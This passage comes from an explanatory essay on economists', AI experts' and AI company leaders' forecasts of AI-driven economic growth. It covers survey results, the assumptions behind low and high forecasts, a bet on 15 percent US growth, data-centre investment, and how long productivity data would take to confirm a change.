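| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

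The economists were more optimistic than most official forecasters. Eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for 2025–29 were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. For 2045–49 they found only two, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

Economists were much less certain about a world with rapid AI progress. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2045–49 was 1 to 7 percent, and the AI experts' range was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. These ranges use the median answers, so they don't reflect outliers. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' answers, the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent if AI progress is rapid. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, which implies a 1 to 2 percent chance of both rapid progress and growth above 8.4 percent.

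The most common reason for expecting modest growth was that firms would take a long time to adopt AI, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Economists also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of chips and power. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

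Another reason is that fewer people would work. Economists expected that with rapid AI progress, the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They expected output per hour to grow 4.0 percent a year by then, faster than their forecast for total output.

In the simple model of full automation, growth stays near 3 percent unless investment or the productivity of machines rises. The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth when machines can do most jobs therefore makes sense if they expect little change in either. However, AI that surpassed people at research would probably make machines more productive.

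Only about 3 percent of the experts invited by Karger and colleagues completed the survey, and two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The survey prominently showed respondents historical growth rates, which may have pulled their answers towards those rates. Respondents to a separate survey in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were similar.

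### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", a line that Karger and colleagues quote. On this view, people who forecast 2 percent growth and people who forecast 20 percent would mostly agree if they expected the same AI.

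Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion by measuring where the spread in their respondents' forecasts came from. If $g$ is growth and $S$ is the AI scenario, the total variance of $g$ is

$$\text{Var}(g) = \text{E}\left[\text{Var}(g \mid S)\right] + \text{Var}\left(\text{E}[g \mid S]\right).$$

The first term is the spread that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the spread that comes from not knowing the scenario. They then divided each term into people's own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the shares of the total were:

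| | Own uncertainty (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given AI scenario | 78.7 | 16.1 |
| Differences between AI scenarios | 4.9 | 0.3 |

Disagreement about how AI progress would affect growth was therefore about 50 times as important as disagreement about how fast AI would progress. A rough calculation shows why. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent. Their median growth forecasts for slow and rapid progress were only 1.3 percentage points apart, so moving from a 7 to a 20 percent chance changes expected growth by less than 0.2 points. But the middle half of growth forecasts under rapid progress ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

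The result would be very different for someone who expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20 percent. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent would then add more than 2 percentage points to expected growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme views in the AI industry. They also note that two people may imagine somewhat different AI under the same scenario, and their method would count that difference as disagreement about the economy.

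Both conclusions can be right because the published forecasts Cunningham collected assume very different kinds of AI, while Karger and colleagues asked everyone about the same three scenarios.

### What the low forecasts assume

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham's collection includes estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, and Anton Korinek with Donghyun Suh. It also covers Epoch AI's GATE model and work by Goldman Sachs, the IMF, the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model.

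| Forecast | Added growth (points a year) | Main assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024), US | 0.07 | Firms use it for 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025), US | 0.15 | Labour savings per task rise from 25 to 40% over decades |
| IMF (2025), Europe | 0.2 | Nearly the same as Acemoglu |
| OECD (2024), US | 0.25–0.6 | It saves 30% of costs on the tasks it helps with |
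| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.7–1.3 | It resembles electricity or earlier digital technology, or speeds up tasks that GPT-4 could help with |
| Goldman Sachs (2023), US | 1.5 | It can do tasks of up to medium difficulty, but no physical work |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 in total | It can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE (2025), world | 30 in total by 2035 | It keeps improving as companies add computing power |

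The figures are only roughly comparable, because the lowest ones mostly describe total factor productivity (TFP), while Goldman Sachs forecasts output per worker. The last two are total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them as additions to growth. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The estimates by Acemoglu and the IMF assume almost no further progress in AI. They start from a list of tasks that researchers in 2023 thought language models could speed up, and ask how many of them firms will find it profitable to automate. Acemoglu's result comes from multiplying four numbers:

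$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.0071.$$

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years. He assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that automating 23 percent of those will pay off within that time. He also assumes that AI cuts the labour cost of each automated task by 27 percent, and that labour makes up about 57 percent of the task's total cost. He then lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

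Capable AI would change these inputs a lot. If AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, and firms used it for 60 percent of those and halved the labour cost of the tasks they used it for, the same formula would give a gain of 10 percent in ten years, or about 1 percent a year. That is 14 times Acemoglu's estimate but far below double-digit growth. The formula leaves out faster research, new products and the extra investment that AI might attract, which are the main sources of growth in the most optimistic forecasts.

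The OECD estimate also starts from the gains that existing tools have produced. The Penn Wharton estimate assumes that AI improves somewhat but leaves out new products. These low figures are therefore useful estimates of what AI similar to the 2023–25 systems could add, but they are of little use for estimating the effects of AI that can do most work.

### What AI company leaders have said

*Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* describes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic considered sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year plausible once AI speeds up science. He gave a range of 10 to 15 percent in a New York Times interview on 12 February, which Moll and Imas link to.

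Amodei also mentioned "the 10-20% growth rate" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He worried that growth could reach 50 percent around Silicon Valley and hardly change elsewhere. The San Francisco Bay Area produces roughly 4 or 5 percent of American output, so if it grew 50 percent while the rest of the country grew 2 percent, national growth would be only about 4 percent in the first year.

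In the same interview, Amodei gave a 90 percent chance that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He expected businesses to adopt AI much faster than any earlier technology, but said that security checks, legal approval and reorganisation would still take time. The economists also expect a delay, but a much longer one.

Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). That requires growth of 12 to 15 percent a year, starting immediately.

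Leaders of AI companies can see unreleased systems and know how fast their own sales are growing. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in each of the three years to 2025. But these leaders also need investors to believe in fast growth, and building AI successfully does not make them experts on how quickly hospitals or construction firms will use it.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

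In August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together bet 60,000 dollars on very fast growth, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho together bet 240,000 dollars against it. MacAskill, a philosopher and co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, bet 10,000 dollars against Moll's 40,000. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person in the United States is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. If GDP per person has been rising steadily, this means growth of at least 15 percent over the past year.

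Because the bet measures growth from a peak, recovering from a recession does not count as a win. If output per person fell 15 percent in a recession and returned to its old level within a year, it would grow 17.6 percent that year, but people would be no richer than before the recession. Several years of moderate growth cannot add up to a win either, because the peak rises as the economy grows.

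The terms use output per person, so growth that comes only from a larger population does not count. They also count only humans as people. If official statistics ever included AI systems in the population, output per person could fall even during an economic boom.

The bet uses the official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so neither side can choose a more favourable measure later. This probably makes it harder for MacAskill's side to win, because real GDP leaves out most of the value of free AI services. First estimates can be wrong, so if growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the two sides use the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Revisions made after the bet is settled do not change the result.

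The payments rise with consumer prices, so inflation will not reduce their real value. Neither side has to set money aside in advance, so neither loses seven years of interest. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

At odds of 4 to 1, the two sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Their true beliefs may be further apart than the odds suggest. People who win because of a boom will probably be richer already, so an extra dollar will be worth less to them, and they should want better odds than their beliefs alone require. MacAskill's planned donation weakens this effect, because a charity might value the money just as much.

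The threshold is very high, since American output last grew this fast in the Second World War.

### What companies' spending implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five largest builders of AI data centres, spent 155 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2022 and 381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. The companies' forecasts and analysts' estimates add up to 755 billion for 2026, or about 2.4 percent of American GDP. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

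Wachter and Wachter calculated how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the companies' 2022 spending of 155 billion dollars was just enough to replace what wore out. This implies that the companies had AI capital of $155/0.25 = 620$ billion dollars in 2022. Including an estimate for 2027, the companies will invest 2,452 billion dollars from 2024 to 2027.

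In the model, companies want their capital to grow in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of $x$, they must replace the equipment that wore out in the first year, expand their capital to $x$ times its old size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total investment, as a multiple of the original capital, is therefore

$$\frac{2452}{620} = 0.25 + (x-1) + 3 \times 0.25\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \approx 2.7.$$

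This rise in AI productivity would by itself raise American GDP by about 5 percent by 2030. That is seven times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, in less than half the time. Spread over four years, it would add a little more than 1 percentage point a year to growth.

Their more dramatic results depend on the assumption that AI has a 50 percent chance of a further breakthrough, another 2.7-fold jump, in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. If both jumps happen, a scenario they call "singularity", AI adds 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030, although the figure in the paper's introduction is about 40. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty. The spending data do not show that such jumps are likely.

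The paper's summary also gives expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year. This is the dividend growth rate implied by stock prices, and Wachter and Wachter treat it as the growth rate of the AI sector. Dividends on large American companies are about 1 percent of share prices, and investors need a return of around 8 percent, so dividends must grow about 7 percent a year to provide the rest. But companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If total payouts were 2.5 percent of share prices, those payouts would have to grow only 5.5 percent a year.

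The companies may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the spending with the fibre-optic cables that firms laid in the late 1990s for customers who never came. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. But the calculation assumes that the companies expect only to break even. If they expect large profits, they must expect AI productivity to rise more than 2.7-fold.

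### American growth in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 percent in three months, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Growth was about as fast in the third quarter of 2025, but output at the end of that year was only 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, above the 1.5 percent a year of 1973–95 but well below the almost 3 percent of 1995–2004. Economists in the Karger survey expected about 2.0 percent a year for 2025–29 overall and 3.2 percent if AI progress was rapid.

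So far AI has raised GDP mostly through data centre construction and much less by helping firms produce more. The construction counts as investment whether or not the data centres prove useful. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth over the year to the end of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. Without that spending, companies' investment in equipment would have fallen.

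The share for 2026 is probably larger. The five companies' planned spending rises by 374 billion dollars, equal to about 1.2 percent of American GDP. But some of the money goes to data centres in other countries, and many of the chips come from Taiwan. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so if half of the extra spending went abroad, AI investment would add only about 0.6 percentage points to American growth. Axios reported that the government raised its estimate for the third quarter partly because of AI-driven business investment and partly because people spent more.

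The effect of using AI was still small. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI helped with 1.4 percent of tasks in mid-2026. If it made those tasks 35 percent more productive, and labour receives 60 percent of income, the total gain was about 0.3 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Karger and colleagues used an estimate that 3.35 percent of working hours in 2024 involved AI help. That share would give about 0.2 points a year.

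Investment raises growth only while it keeps increasing. If the five companies' spending rises to 1,090 billion dollars in 2027, as Wachter and Wachter estimate, the increase will again equal about 1 percent of GDP before subtracting imports. If spending stayed at that level in 2028, data centres would still be a large industry, but building them would add nothing to growth. From then on, any extra growth would have to come from using them.

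### How long it would take to be sure

One good quarter is weak evidence because quarterly figures jump around so much. Outside major crises, quarterly growth in output per hour, stated at an annual rate, has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Averaging over $n$ quarters divides this by $\sqrt{n}$. For a rise in growth of $\Delta$ points to be twice as large as the typical error in the average, we need

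$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2.5}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

quarters. The table shows the result if growth in output per hour had been 2 percent a year.

| New growth rate (% a year) | Quarters needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |

This test would take 18 quarters, or four and a half years, to distinguish the 3.2 percent growth that economists expected with rapid AI progress from the 2.0 percent in their overall forecast. Double-digit growth would be obvious almost immediately. In practice each case would take longer, because strong quarters tend to cluster in booms and statisticians may revise the figures for years. If output per hour grew more than 4 percent a year for two years, that would be strong evidence of a real change.

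A few years of fast growth would not show that the change would last. American GDP grew more than 4 percent in each year from 1997 to 2000, and someone looking at 12 quarters of data in early 2000 could easily have mistaken the boom for a permanent change. Growth then slowed. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that 1992–2001 was the last ten-year period in which American growth averaged more than 3.5 percent.

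Output per hour is a better series to watch than GDP because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more. But it can rise when firms buy more equipment, or when they lay off their least productive workers. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes the effect of extra equipment. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly estimate of TFP that also adjusts for how hard firms use their workers and machines.

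Productivity data by industry would help separate the effects of using AI from those of investing in it. If productivity rose only in chipmaking and data centres, the pattern would resemble the early computer boom. Faster productivity growth in insurance, law, health care and construction would show that other firms were getting much more done with AI. Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and other income, is a useful check on GDP because the two should be equal but are calculated from different data.

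The most informative period may come after AI investment stops rising. If productivity outside the AI industry kept growing 4 percent a year or more for two or three years after that, rising investment could no longer explain that growth.
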